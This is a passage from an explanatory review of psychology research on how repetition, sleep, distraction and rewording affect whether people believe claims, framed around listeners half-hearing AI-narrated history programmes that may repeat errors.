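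The students in Varao Sousa and colleagues' study looked at a blank white screen as they listened, which invites daydreaming. People who listen while cooking or doing another light chore might have fewer stray thoughts, or the chore might distract them. The students were also hearing a popular author read his own book. Those who found a passage less interesting reported more mind wandering, so people's minds would probably wander more often during the repetitive AI-made biographies that reporters have described, which may protect them from the errors in the narration.

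### Speech during sleep

Long history videos keep playing after their viewers fall asleep. By the time of Eich's paper, decades of tests had found that people could deliberately recall almost nothing they had heard while asleep. But the sleeping brain does respond to speech. *Word encoding during sleep is suggested by correlations between word-evoked up-states*, from 2014, cites recordings in which the brain responded differently to sensible and nonsensical sentences, and to the sleeper's own name and other names. At that time there was still no sound evidence that sleepers could learn anything verbal, though they could learn to breathe more deeply when they heard a tone that had accompanied a pleasant smell.

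Researchers have since found some verbal learning during sleep. In *Learning New Vocabulary Implicitly During Sleep Transfers With Cross-Modal Generalization Into Wakefulness* (2022), Koroma, Elbaz and colleagues played unfamiliar Japanese words to 22 sleepers along with sounds that indicated their meaning, as a bark might indicate a dog. After waking, the participants could match the words to pictures but were unaware that they knew the words.

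*Episodic long-term memory formation during slow-wave sleep* describes an experiment in which people heard made-up words paired with "translations" during deep sleep, when the brain's electrical activity rises and falls in slow waves. Learning seems to require a wave to peak when the brain links the two words, about half a second after they begin. A video's narration isn't timed to the listener's brain waves, so its words will sometimes coincide with a peak, but only by chance.

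In all of this work, sleepers learned to associate one item with another. To understand a claim about the Tour de France, a listener must combine several parts correctly, and these experiments give no reason to think that a sleeper can do this. The minutes before sleep are more of a concern, because a drowsy listener still follows some sentences and is not inclined to question them. Sleep researchers generally wait until people are fully asleep before playing them anything, so it is hard to say how much she remembers.

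### Learning without involvement

People can be exposed to background media for years, far longer than a laboratory session lasts. The advertising researcher Herbert Krugman argued in 1965 that television commercials work through slow accumulation, which he called "learning without involvement". By involvement he meant the conscious connections viewers make between a message and their own lives, not how much attention they pay. Viewers make few such connections during a commercial, so they have little reason to resist it. Repetition gradually changes which qualities of a product they think of first. They may not notice any change until they are in a shop, and their opinion of the product may shift only after they have bought it.

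Krugman was describing people who encode a message but don't scrutinise it, so his theory doesn't conflict with Cherry's results, which concern people who barely encode the message at all. He argued for the theory more than he tested it. His main evidence was that viewers remembered the first and last commercials in a series best, as people do with lists of nonsense syllables, and he inferred that both kinds of material are learned in the same uninvolved way.

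Better evidence comes from New Jersey, where northern residents got most of their television from New York City and southern residents got theirs from Philadelphia. In 1984 Zukin and Snyder compared what people in the two areas knew about a New York mayoral race in which none of them could vote. Residents in the New York broadcast area knew more about the candidates, including residents with little interest in the subject. They apparently picked up the information because it was on television all the time.

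This is good evidence that people learn things they had no wish to learn, but weaker evidence that they learn without paying attention, since a bored viewer can still be watching when a candidate's name comes up. People in northern New Jersey were also more likely to work in New York or talk to people who lived there. Knowing who is running for mayor is also much simpler than believing a particular statement about a candidate.

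The New York stations also repeated the same names to a large audience day after day, which few AI-made shows could do alone. Many small shows might do this together if they copied the same mistake from one web page, but only people who listened to several of the shows would hear it repeated.

### What gets through at each level of attention

| | Ignoring the voice | Half-listening | Asleep |
|---|---|---|---|
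| **Sound** | People can tell speech from a tone and a man from a woman. | People hear it normally. | The brain responds, but people remember almost nothing on waking. |
| **Single words** | Most people miss even their own name. Some words still affect later spelling. | People remember many of them. | People can learn associations between pairs without knowing it. |
| **Topic** | People usually can't say what the speech was about. | People can usually follow it, judging by their test scores. | No good evidence of learning. |
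| **Whole claims** | No good evidence of learning. | People learn some, but often fewer than they would by reading. | No good evidence of learning. |

The cook spends most of her time in the middle column and moves to the first when a pan boils over. Her "half-listening" could mean that she switches between full attention and none, catching some sentences whole and missing others. It could also mean that she follows everything with partial attention, taking in the words without the effort needed to connect them with what she already knows. The mind-wandering questions can't distinguish between these possibilities because they allow only a yes or a no. If she switches, she misses some claims but can still question the ones she hears, whereas with partial attention she may take in a false claim when she is least able to doubt it.

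## How repetition makes claims seem true

Once a claim has left a trace in someone's memory, it tends to seem truer the next time it comes up. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino reported this in 1977, and psychologists have since found the same with trivia, rumours, advertisements and fake news. A single earlier exposure has a small effect. Each further exposure adds less than the one before, and the effect fades over the following weeks.

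### The standard experiment

Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, describe the original study. People rated the truth of plausible statements, some true ("Lithium is the lightest of all metals") and some false ("The capybara is the largest of the marsupials"). Two weeks later, and again two weeks after that, they rated a mixture of repeated and new statements. Their ratings of the repeated statements rose from session to session, by as much for false statements as for true ones.

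Most later experiments leave out the first round of truth ratings, because judging a statement at first sight weakens the effect. Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021), in *The Trajectory of Truth*, ran a typical modern version with 567 British adults. It had three parts:

- **Exposure.** Participants read 64 trivia statements that few people would know, half of them false, and sorted each into a topic such as geography or sport.
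- **Delay.** Some statements came up again immediately, and others after a day, a week or a month.
- **Test.** Each time, participants rated 16 old statements and 16 new ones from 1 (definitely false) to 7 (definitely true).

In the immediate test, old statements averaged 4.80 and new ones 4.12, a difference of 0.68 points. Each statement was old for some participants and new for others, so the difference can't have come from the old statements being more plausible to begin with.

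The mixture of old and new statements may matter, because a repeated statement might feel familiar mainly when the ones around it don't. Hassan and Barber chose a mixed list partly because it makes the effect more likely to appear. When the cook's colleague brings up the Tour de France at lunch, there is no list of unfamiliar statements to compare it with. Only five of the 366 results that Ye and colleagues pooled come from experiments in which one group rated only old statements and another rated only new ones. The average effect in those five is 0.17, but the margin of error is so wide that the true effect could be zero or larger than usual.

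### How large the effect is

Ye and colleagues excluded experiments that showed a statement more than once before the test, so their pooled estimate of g = 0.37, from 31,184 participants, is for the effect of a single earlier exposure.

It is easier to picture as a contest between two ratings. Take one rating of a repeated statement and one of a new statement at random. If ratings follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve with the same spread for old and new statements, and the two ratings are independent, the chance that the repeated statement scores higher is

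$$P = \Phi\left(\frac{g}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a normal curve lying below a value. With g = 0.37, the repeated statement wins about 60% of the time, against 50% if repetition did nothing. Real ratings are whole numbers on a short scale and often tie, so this is only a guide.

Under the same assumptions, if half of all listeners would lean towards "true" when they first hear a claim, about 64% would do so when they hear it again.

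For news headlines the pooled effect is only 0.17, which means a repeated headline has a 55% chance of being rated truer than a new one. Trivia studies use statements that almost nobody can judge, whereas headline studies often use real and fake stories from social media, which people can frequently tell apart. Ye and colleagues also suggest that the look of a social media post may make readers more cautious. A bedtime history video is more like the trivia, and an AI-generated news bulletin is more like the headlines.

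The published record probably exaggerates the effect. Small, imprecise studies reported larger effects than precise ones, and few small studies reported finding no effect. This pattern would arise if researchers tended not to publish disappointing results. Ye and colleagues corrected for it by modelling how the reported effect grows with imprecision and estimating what a perfectly precise study would find, which gave the 0.37. They warn that this method is less accurate when studies differ greatly, as these do. But larger studies with analysis plans registered in advance, including one by Henderson and colleagues, also find the effect, so publication bias can't account for all of it.

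### Why repetition feels like truth

The most common explanation is processing fluency, which is how easy a message feels to take in. A sentence is easier to process the second time, and people mistake that ease for a sign that the sentence is true. The mistake is understandable because there is usually one true version of a fact and many possible false ones, so the version a person hears repeatedly has a better than average chance of being right.

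Some of the best evidence for this account comes from experiments without repetition. Hassan and Barber cite experiments in which people rated statements as truer when the font was easy to read or the speech was easy to understand. A clear synthetic narrator may therefore seem slightly more believable than a human who speaks unclearly, even before repeating anything. Researchers have also reversed the effect of repetition by teaching people to associate ease with falsehood, which is hard to explain unless people were using ease as a clue to whether a statement is true.

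Christian Unkelbach and Sarah Rom proposed a different explanation, called referential theory, in 2017. They argued that a statement refers to several things in memory, and that people judge it true when those things fit together. The cook knows of the Tour de France and has some idea of the year 1903, but she has never connected them. Hearing the programme links the race, the date and "every year" in her memory, so the claim seems coherent when her colleague repeats it.

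The two accounts are compatible. Riesthuis and Woods (2023), in *That's just like, your opinion, man*, treat referential theory as an explanation of where fluency comes from, since a statement whose parts already fit together is easier to process. But the two accounts could make different predictions about sentences that share words and differ in meaning. Suppose the colleague says that the Tour de France has *not* run every year since 1903. Nearly every word is familiar from the programme. If familiar words alone made a sentence feel easy to process, and that ease alone made it seem true, this sentence should gain credibility too. Referential theory predicts no gain, because the sentence contradicts the link in the cook's memory.

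According to Ye and colleagues, Udry and Barber side with referential theory on this point and argue that a repetition has an effect only if it keeps the original meaning. The pooled data can't test this, because Ye and colleagues excluded experiments with contradictory repetitions. A supporter of the fluency account could make the same prediction by arguing that the effect depends on how easily people grasp a meaning. Stump, Schumacher and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect*, call this ease conceptual fluency, as opposed to the perceptual fluency that comes from seeing or hearing the same words.

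Mattavelli, Bianchi and Motterlini (2025) note that people tend to underestimate how much repetition affects their own judgements of truth, so the cook is unlikely to correct for it.

### What further repetitions add

Hassan and Barber measured how the effect grows with repetition. Participants rated how interesting they found true but obscure trivia, such as the length of a giraffe's pregnancy. Some items appeared once and others up to 9 times in the first experiment or 27 times in the second. A week later, the 51 people in the first experiment and the 57 in the second rated the truth of these items and of new ones on a six-point scale.

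| Times shown a week earlier | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (new) | 3.76 | 3.64 |
| 1 | 4.27 | 4.26 |
| 3 | 4.51 | |
| 5 | 4.49 | |
| 7 | 4.49 | |
| 9 | 4.69 | 4.78 |
| 18 | | 4.72 |
| 27 | | 4.87 |

In the second experiment, one showing produced half the gain that 27 showings did. In both experiments, a logarithmic curve, on which each doubling of the number of showings adds about the same amount, fitted the ratings better than a straight line. Beyond nine showings, the differences were too small to distinguish from chance.

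Obvious repetition can also reduce belief in a claim. In a study by Koch and Zerback, summarised by Hassan and Barber, people read a newspaper interview in which the founder of a microcredit system said one, three, five or seven times that microcredit had reduced poverty. Repetition directly made the claim more believable, but it also made readers suspect an attempt to persuade them and trust the speaker less, which lowered their belief. An AI script that keeps repeating one sentence could have the same problem, at least with listeners attentive enough to notice.

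Repetition can also increase trust in a speaker, though. *Repeating Statements Increases Source Credibility* (2025) tested for this effect in four experiments and found it.

### How quickly the effect fades

In Henderson and colleagues' experiment, the gap between ratings of old and new statements fell from 0.68 in the immediate test to 0.39 after a day, 0.27 after a week and 0.14 after a month. Ratings of new statements barely changed, so the gap shrank because ratings of old ones fell. The share of participants who rated old statements higher on average also fell, from 75% in the immediate test to 61% after a month.

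The cook hears the claim once and encounters it again three weeks later. Based on these figures, the repetition would probably raise the claim's perceived truth by 0.14 to 0.27 points on a seven-point scale. That would seldom turn disbelief into belief, but it could sway someone who had no opinion.

Ye and colleagues found no such steady decline in their pooled data. The effect was 0.36 for tests between two days and a week after exposure and 0.25 for later tests, a difference well within the margin of error. Henderson and colleagues' result deserves more weight on this point because they tested the same people, with the same kind of statements, at every delay. A comparison across studies mixes the effect of delay with every other difference between the studies, and those differences can be large. In both of Hassan and Barber's experiments, a single showing a week earlier raised ratings by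 more than half a point. That is about twice the gain Henderson and colleagues found after a week, even though Hassan and Barber used a shorter scale.

The decline also fits the idea that the effect depends on a feeling of ease or familiarity that wears off. It counts against another explanation, proposed by some psychologists, that people forget where they first encountered a statement and then credit it to a better source. If that were the main cause, the effect should have grown as memory of the source faded.

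### Repetition in daily life

Laboratory studies usually repeat claims minutes apart in a single session. In *The effects of repetition on belief in naturalistic settings*, Fazio, Pillai and Patel (2022) spread the repetitions over 15 days of ordinary life by texting people trivia statements. They recruited Americans through the online work platform Mechanical Turk in May 2020 and sent them five statements a day between 11 a.m. and 7 p.m. Participants had a day to reply to each text with a rating, from 1 to 6, of how interesting the statement was. They knew from the start that some statements would be false.

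On day 16, participants rated the truth of ten key statements on a six-point scale. Five were true ("Kingston is the capital of Jamaica") and five false ("Lima is the capital of Chile"). The researchers counted the final survey as a viewing, so a statement "seen once" appeared only in that survey, while one "seen 16 times" had also arrived by text on all 15 previous days. Other statements were seen two, four or eight times. Ten groups of participants received the statements on different schedules, so that each statement was tested at each number of viewings.

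Of the 576 people who received texts, 509 answered at least half and 436 finished the survey. The researchers dropped ratings of any statement that a participant admitted looking up, which left 4,312 ratings from 435 people.

Belief rose with repetition, and a logarithmic curve again fitted best. The researchers coded each doubling of the number of viewings as one step, and the fitted rating rose by 0.25 of a point per step. The first step, from new to seen once before, is the ordinary illusory truth effect, and 0.25 is close to the 0.3 that Ye and colleagues' estimate implies on a six-point scale. Four steps, from one viewing to 16, add up to about a full point. (Elsewhere the paper describes 0.25 as the gain per unit of natural logarithm, which would make the total about 0.7.)

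True and false statements gained equally from repetition. True ones started 0.93 of a point higher, presumably because some participants half-knew them. Assuming the step is a doubling, a false statement rose from about 3.4, just on the "false" side of the scale's midpoint, to about 4.4 after 15 texts. That made it roughly as credible as a true statement that people were seeing for the first time. There were only five statements of each kind, so the initial gap might be different for another set.

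Participants believed statements about equally whether they received them on consecutive days just before the survey or every second, fourth or eighth day. But the consecutive texts were also the most recent, so an increase in belief from spacing could have cancelled out an increase from recency.

#### Why the curve flattens

Fazio and colleagues then asked whether existing theory could produce the curve they had found. They adapted MINERVA 2, a computer model of memory in which every experience leaves its own imperfect copy. The model represents a statement as a string of 100 features and copies 60% of them each time the statement appears. At the test, it compares the statement with every copy in memory and gives each a similarity score $s_i$ between 0 and 1. The sum of the cubed scores stands for familiarity, and the truth rating depends on how familiar the statement is compared with a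 baseline:

$$I = \sum_i s_i^3, \qquad \text{rating} = T + M\,(I - I_{\text{baseline}})$$

$T$ is the average rating, and $M$ sets how strongly familiarity affects it. Cubing the scores makes close matches count for much more than weak ones.

This version couldn't reproduce the results. It stored an equally good copy at every repetition, so familiarity rose at a steady rate, whereas people's ratings levelled off. The researchers got a good match by adding one assumption, that the model copies less of a statement the more familiar it already is. They suggest that people may pay less attention to something they have seen before, but acknowledge that another mechanism could produce the same curve.

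Participants had to reply to each text message, so they had to read it, whereas background audio keeps playing whether or not anyone is following. However, the shape of the curve suggests that missing some repetitions may not matter much. Suppose a claim plays eight times while someone cooks, and she takes in four of those repetitions as fully as the participants took in their texts. On the fitted curve, her truth rating would be only about 0.2 of a point lower than if she had caught all eight. This estimate may not apply if she half-hears all eight.

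Pillai used the same method to study moral judgement, showing 607 people headlines about corporate wrongdoing, such as a cosmetics company harming animals. After 15 days, participants judged wrongdoing they had read about repeatedly as less unethical than wrongdoing that was new to them. Repetition may therefore weaken the moral reaction that accurate news would ordinarily provoke.

### When listeners know better

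In *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (2015), Lisa Fazio and three colleagues found that repetition raised belief even in statements that contradicted what participants knew, such as the claim that the leopard is the fastest land animal. They called this knowledge neglect. Psychologists had long assumed that repetition could sway people only when they didn't know the answer.

Their interpretation rests partly on a comparison of two models of how people answer "true" or "false". Let $F$ be the chance that a statement feels fluent enough to seem true, $K$ the chance that a person retrieves the right answer, and $G$ the chance of guessing "true". If fluency comes first, people consult their knowledge only when a statement doesn't feel fluent. If knowledge comes first, fluency matters only when they can't retrieve the answer. For a false statement, the chance of answering "true"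 is then

$$P_{\text{fluency first}} = F + (1-F)(1-K)\,G$$

$$P_{\text{knowledge first}} = (1-K)\,[F + (1-F)\,G]$$

A hypothetical example shows how much the order matters. Suppose people can reject a falsehood from knowledge 90% of the time, they guess "true" half the time when neither knowledge nor fluency settles the answer, and repetition raises $F$ from 0.1 to 0.2. If fluency comes first, acceptance rises from 14.5% to 24%. If knowledge comes first, it rises from 5.5% to 6%.

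The 2015 data favoured the fluency-first model. *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) found two faults in the comparison. The original knowledge-first model had more unknown quantities than the data could determine. It also assumed that people recognise a falsehood as easily as a truth. Rejecting a false statement takes an extra step, because a person must recall the right answer and then notice that the statement conflicts with it. With both faults corrected, the two models did about equally well on seven existing datasets.

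The researchers then ran an experiment to distinguish the knowledge-first model from the fluency-first model, in which 198 people judged true statements, plausible falsehoods and blatantly implausible ones. Repetition had an effect of 0.37 standard deviations on the true statements, 0.25 on the plausible falsehoods and 0.17 on the implausible ones. The knowledge-first model fitted these results well, and the fluency-first model fitted them badly.

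In a second experiment, 126 people in Germany saw either a helpful or an irrelevant hint before each statement. Helpful hints made them much better at telling true statements from false ones but did not reduce the effect of repetition. The knowledge-first model still fitted the data better than its rival, though not well.

Knowledge therefore seems to offer partial protection, and how much depends on how sure people are and how readily the right answer comes to mind. *Repetition increases perceived truth equally for plausible and implausible statements* (Fazio, Rand and Pennycook, 2019) argues that repetition raises belief in every kind of statement, but the newer results suggest that it does so less for absurd ones. Absurd statements aren't the main worry with synthetic history programmes, though. Most listeners have no idea whether the Tour de France stopped for the wars, or could work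 it out only if they paused to think.

### Opinions and climate claims

Riesthuis and Woods tested whether repetition makes opinions seem truer, as it does with factual claims. Researchers often cite a 1989 study as proof that it does, but Riesthuis and Woods point out that the study's key result was not statistically significant. In their own three experiments, with a total of 552 people, the effect depended on what participants did with an opinion when they first saw it. Those who sorted statements by topic later rated repeated opinions as truer. When participants had labelled a statement as an opinion, the effect disappeared, and for non-political opinions ("The refrigerator was the greatest invention of the 1700s") it reversed.

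Someone listening to a podcast in the kitchen is unlikely to consider whether each sentence is fact or opinion. Narration also tends to mix the two. For example, a narrator may give the date of a king's coronation and then a judgment of his character in the same tone.

Repetition can also make claims that conflict with people's convictions seem more true. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* (Jiang, Schwarz and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with Americans who accepted climate science. Participants saw claims for eight seconds each, some in line with the science and some sceptical of it. About 15 minutes later, they rated the truth of these and new claims on a six-point scale. In the larger experiment, with 110 people, seeing a sceptical claim once before raised its average rating from 3.18 to 3.78, across the midpoint of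 3.5. Among the 36 people classed as "Alarmed" about climate change by a standard questionnaire, the average rose from 2.97 to 3.50.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that repetition helped both kinds of claim to a similar extent. In both experiments, however, the claims that agreed with participants' views gained about a quarter of a point more, and the samples were too small to tell whether this difference was real or due to chance. The delay was also short, and Henderson and colleagues' results suggest that much of the gain would have disappeared within a day or two. The experiments do show that repetition can make a claim seem truer even to people who strongly disagree with it.

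### One claim in many wordings

Human broadcasters repeat themselves, but rewording a claim takes effort. A language model can reword one sentence about the Tour de France thirty times, each for a different show with its own presenter. These versions work as repetitions only if hearing a claim again makes it seem truer even when the wording changes.

Repetition seems to make a claim more believable even when the claim is reworded. Ye and colleagues separated results in which the test statement matched the original word for word from those in which it kept only the gist. The pooled effect was 0.36 for exact repetition and 0.63 for gist. This is not evidence that paraphrase works better, because only 16 of the 366 results involved gist and the plausible range for their average runs from 0.35 to 0.91. After allowing for other differences between the studies, Ye and colleagues found no reliable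 difference between the two. But even 0.35 is about as large as the effect of exact repetition, so rewording a claim probably doesn't destroy the effect.

The results for larger numbers of repetitions are harder to extend to paraphrase. Hassan and Barber, Henderson and colleagues, and Fazio and colleagues all repeated their statements word for word, so their curves might not hold for thirty different wordings. Varied wording could increase belief more than exact repetition does, for two reasons. If the curve flattens because people stop attending to sentences they recognise, they might attend more closely to a new wording and remember it better. Varied wording also makes the repetition less obvious, so it is less likely to arouse the suspicion that Koch and Zerback's readers felt. A direct test would give one group a claim in eight AI-written versions and another group the same sentence eight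 times, then compare their truth ratings a few weeks later.

However, if Udry and Barber are right that a repetition must keep its meaning to make a claim more believable, the effect on listeners depends on where an AI system's errors come from. If thirty scripts each contain a different invented date for the first Tour, listeners hear thirty separate claims that do little to make each other believable. Copied errors are more dangerous to anyone who hears several of the scripts, because the same wrong date is repeated each time.

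## How distraction changes the effect of repetition

Repeating a claim makes it seem more true, and the effect is strongest when people take in the claim without asking whether it is true. Judging the claim's truth at first exposure removes most of the effect, at least for a day or two. Distraction also seems to weaken the effect, although the evidence comes mainly from three experiments with written trivia.

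### Taking claims in without judging them

Ye and colleagues sorted the results they pooled by what participants did when they first encountered each statement.

| What participants did | Number of results | Effect of repetition (g) | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged whether the statement was true | 78 | 0.10 | −0.03 to 0.23 |
| Did an unrelated task, such as rating how interesting it was | 213 | 0.42 | 0.34 to 0.50 |
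| Read or heard it without judging anything | 73 | 0.47 | 0.34 to 0.60 |

A repeated statement is rated higher than a new one about 63% of the time after passive reading or listening, but only 53% of the time after a truth judgement. The small difference between 0.42 and 0.47 could easily be due to chance.

Most of the "unrelated" tasks concerned the statement itself, so the 0.42 doesn't measure the effect of repetition on distracted people. Someone has to read a whole statement about a giraffe's pregnancy to say how interesting it is, so the task may help her take it in. People in the passive group weren't distracted either, though some had to nod or shake their heads.

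Advertising researchers had found a similar result decades earlier. Hawkins and Hoch (1992), in *Low-Involvement Learning*, ran three experiments with trivia about consumer products. According to Hassan and Barber, people in the "low-involvement" condition rated how easy each statement was to understand, while people in the "high-involvement" condition rated how true it was. Repetition raised belief more among those who rated ease, and more still when they rehearsed the statements by rote, which made the statements more familiar without prompting anyone to evaluate them. Statements seemed truer when they produced what Hawkins and Hoch call an "it rings a bell" reaction.

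Low involvement in this sense is very different from inattention. Rehearsing a sentence by rote takes effort, and it strengthens encoding without any scrutiny of the claim. Hassan and Barber blur this distinction when they suggest that boredom in their long online sessions may have enlarged the effect they found. Bored participants may stop questioning the statements, but they may also stop reading them, and Hawkins and Hoch's results don't show what happens in that case.

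### Why judging a claim protects people

The best evidence on truth judgements comes from four experiments by Brashier, Eliseev and Marsh (2020), in *An Initial Accuracy Focus Prevents Illusory Truth*. Participants rated statements for either interest or truth, then rated the truth of those statements and new ones. The false statements contradicted either well-known facts ("The largest ocean on Earth is the Atlantic") or obscure ones ("Billy the Kid's last name is Garrett").

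In the third experiment, 68 students also took a multiple-choice quiz at the end, which established the facts each of them knew. On a six-point scale, with higher numbers for truer, their average ratings of the falsehoods were:

| First rating | Student knew the right answer: new → repeated | Student didn't know: new → repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Interest | 2.66 → 2.95 | 3.93 → 4.07 |
| Truth | 2.44 → 2.32 | 3.87 → 4.02 |

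Judging truth at the start stopped repetition from raising belief in falsehoods that students had the knowledge to reject. The small drop in belief, from 2.44 to 2.32, could be due to chance. Judging truth did not change the effect of repetition on claims outside their knowledge. A fourth experiment, with 89 students and a two-day gap between the first ratings and the test, found the same pattern.

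Brashier and colleagues conclude that the question "is this true?" prompts people to search their memory for the answer. They considered the simpler explanation that judging truth takes longer, since people in their first experiment spent 5.6 seconds on each truth rating and 4.1 on each interest rating. But extra time or general suspicion should have helped with obscure claims too.

Rating the truth of statements when first reading them can protect people from the effect of repetition, even when they couldn't have known the answers. Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025), in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, tested this with statements about products from invented brands. Repetition raised belief among 527 people who had simply read the statements at first, but had no reliable effect among 519 others who had first rated whether they were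 true. Bell and colleagues suggest that people sometimes remember their earlier verdict and rely on it rather than on how easy the statement feels to process.

It is unclear why Brashier and colleagues' students got no such benefit for obscure claims. One difference is that Bell and colleagues labelled many of their statements as advertising or as the results of scientific studies, which gave people a basis for judging them, whereas a student who has never heard Billy the Kid's surname can only guess. In *An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure*, Calvillo and Smelter (2020) also found some protection for news headlines, which people can often judge from general knowledge.

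People probably don't remember for long whether they judged a claim true or false. Bell and colleagues cite a 2014 experiment in which the effect of repetition returned after a week, even though people had judged the statements at the start. Ye and colleagues put the limit at about two days. Someone who doubts a claim in a podcast may therefore have little protection when she hears it again a week later, unless she knows enough to reject it again.

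Thinking about a claim can also make people believe it more. When participants in Riesthuis and Woods' experiments identified true statements as facts, they later rated those statements as truer than statements they had only sorted by topic. Engaging with a claim strengthens people's memory of it, so engagement protects them only if they find something wrong with the claim.

### Adding a second task

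Ly and colleagues tested distraction more directly. Participants saw 18 trivia claims, one at a time. For distracted participants, each claim appeared alone for three seconds before a line appeared under one of its words, along with a question such as whether the word had fewer than three vowels. People with no second task read each claim for ten seconds. After ten minutes of unrelated reading, everyone rated the truth of 36 claims, half of which they had already seen.

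The first experiment had 132 online participants in three groups. One group counted vowels, another judged whether the thing named by an underlined word was bigger than a shoebox, and the third had no second task. Participants in the first two groups each did their task both when they first saw the claims and at the test. Repetition raised belief overall, and the size of the effect did not differ reliably between the groups.

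In the next two experiments, Ly and colleagues dropped the shoebox question and varied when people counted vowels. The second experiment had 181 online participants and the third 162 university students. The figures below are differences between the average ratings of old and new claims on a six-point scale.

| When people counted vowels | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.61 | 1.26 |
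| At first exposure only | 0.29 | 0.77 |
| At the test only | 0.41 | 0.79 |
| Both times | 0.04 | 0.36 |

In both experiments, repetition had its largest effect on people with no second task and its smallest on those who counted vowels at both first exposure and the test. The researchers had originally predicted the opposite, that distracting people from the question of truth would strengthen the effect. When the first experiment showed no difference, they thought the timing of the distraction might be the reason, and expected repetition to have a larger effect on people who counted vowels only at first exposure than on those who counted only at the test or both times. In the second experiment, the effect was smaller for people who counted only at first exposure than for those who counted only at the test.

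The most relevant comparison for background listening is between people who never counted vowels and people who counted them only at first exposure, because the cook is busy when she hears the programme and free when her colleague repeats the claim. Distraction at first exposure left 48% of the repetition effect in the second experiment and 61% in the third. Judging by the published test statistics, neither drop alone is quite large enough to rule out chance. The two drops average about 0.39 of a point, with a margin of error of about 0.3, so the reduction is probably real but could be small.

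Some of that reduction may come from reading time. At first exposure, people without a task had ten undisturbed seconds with each claim, while people with a task had three. Ye and colleagues found larger effects when statements stayed on screen for more than five seconds (0.48) than when they disappeared sooner (0.39), though this result weakened under some of their assumptions about missing data. Ly and colleagues reply that people who counted vowels only at the test also had ten seconds at first exposure, and repetition still affected them less than people with no task. Reading time therefore can't explain the whole pattern, but it may still have contributed among people who counted vowels at first exposure.

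### Is the loss really a loss of meaning?

Earlier experiments partly support Ly and colleagues' explanation that the second task weakened people's grasp of what the claims meant. In a 1985 experiment, people first saw either a full claim about the temperature of a hen's body or just the topic, "Hen's body temperature". Seeing only the topic produced a smaller effect of repetition when they later judged the full claim. In another experiment, cited by Brashier and colleagues, relating statements to one's own life produced a larger effect than reporting where they appeared on the screen. A listener who hears that the programme is about the Tour de France but misses what it says about the race is in much the same position as the people who saw only the topic.

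However, two of Ly and colleagues' results fit this explanation poorly. People who counted vowels only at the test had read the claims undisturbed, so they should have encoded them as well as anyone. Yet the effect was about a third smaller for them too. Perhaps a familiar claim can't feel easy to process while its reader is counting vowels. If so, distraction weakens the effect of repetition both when people first read a claim and when they later judge it, and the cook would also be less swayed if she were answering a text message when her colleague brought up the race.

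The other awkward result is that counting vowels and judging size did not differ in their effects. Deciding whether something is bigger than a shoebox requires thinking about what a word means, so it should have interfered less. But it requires thinking about only one word, and both tasks may draw attention away from how the words in a claim fit together to give it meaning.

The student project *The Truth Effect and Divided Attention by Picture Memorization* (Erickson, Tjeerdsma and Ostergard, 2025) adds little. The students showed 95 undergraduates a slideshow containing four trivia statements, sometimes with pictures to memorise at the same time. Neither the memory task nor repetition made a difference, so there was no repetition effect for distraction to change.

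### The puzzle of the accurate counters

In all three of Ly and colleagues' experiments, people who did the second task more accurately were also more affected by repetition. The correlation averaged 0.25 across these experiments and an earlier one by the same team, so accuracy accounted for about 6% of the variation between people. This is odd if attention to the task comes at the expense of the claim, because the most careful counters should then have taken in the least of it.

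One explanation is that some people have enough mental capacity to do both tasks at once. In the first two experiments, repetition had about the same effect on people who counted accurately as on people with no second task, and a much smaller effect on those who counted inaccurately. This pattern was weaker in the third experiment and could have been due to chance.

Carelessness would produce the same correlation, because a participant who clicks through an online study at random will count vowels badly and rate old and new claims alike. Carelessness can't explain the difference between the groups, since random assignment should have put just as many careless people in the group with no task. But it undermines the comparison that favours the mental capacity explanation. Selecting the accurate counters removes most of the careless people from the distracted group but not from the group it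 is compared with. The accurate counters might have shown a reduction if they had been compared with equally careful people who had no second task.

The two explanations have different implications for people who are cooking. If capacity matters, an experienced cook who chops without thinking gets nearly the full effect of repetition, like the participants who counted accurately, while a beginner struggling to follow the recipe gets less of it. If the cause was instead carelessness in an online study, the result implies no such difference between cooks.

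### How the findings fit together

Passivity seems to strengthen the effect of repetition, and distraction seems to weaken it, because the experiments compare different groups. Studies of truth judgements compare people who read a claim with people who check it, whereas Ly and colleagues compared people who read a claim with people who read it while doing a task involving vowels. Nobody had asked the undistracted readers to question anything, so they probably did little questioning that the task could interrupt. This may be why distraction did not strengthen the effect as predicted.

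Brashier and colleagues' results with students support this interpretation. The students who rated how interesting the statements were were paying attention, and many knew that the Pacific is the largest ocean, but repetition still raised their belief in falsehoods they had the knowledge to reject. Attentive people don't necessarily scrutinise what they read, at least when they are young adults reading trivia in a laboratory. According to Brashier and colleagues, older adults are more likely to consult their knowledge without a prompt, so distraction might deprive an older radio listener of some protection that students lack even when they are paying attention.

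The effect of repetition should therefore be strongest when a listener understands a claim but doesn't consider whether it is true. Someone listening closely but uncritically is already near that state, so a chore can only weaken the effect on her, by making her miss things. A light chore could strengthen the effect only on someone who had been listening critically.

How much she knows about the subject matters as well. Suppose, roughly in line with Ly and colleagues' results, that distraction at first exposure halves the effect of repetition, and apply this to the ratings from Brashier and colleagues' third experiment:

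| Listener | False claim she could reject from knowledge | False claim outside her knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Attentive and checking | no gain | +0.15 |
| Attentive but not checking | +0.29 | +0.14 |
| Distracted and not checking | about +0.15 | about +0.07 |

The two studies used different claims and people, so the last row is only an illustration. It suggests that distracted listening is worse than careful listening when the listener could have rejected the claim, but better when she couldn't. Much of a bedtime history programme is obscure enough to belong in the right-hand column.

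These calculations assume that a distracted person takes in fewer claims, or fainter versions of them, but she might also take in something slightly different. *Illusory Recollection in Older Adults and Younger Adults Under Divided Attention* reports an experiment in which people studied lists of words closely related to one missing word. When young adults gave the lists their full attention, seeing a list three times instead of once made them less likely to "remember" the missing word. When their attention was divided, repetition made them more likely to "remember" it. The experiment tested memory for words, not belief in claims, but someone who half-hears several programmes about the Tour might similarly pick up their gist and later recall a statement that none of them made.

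### Spoken claims and a radio in the next room

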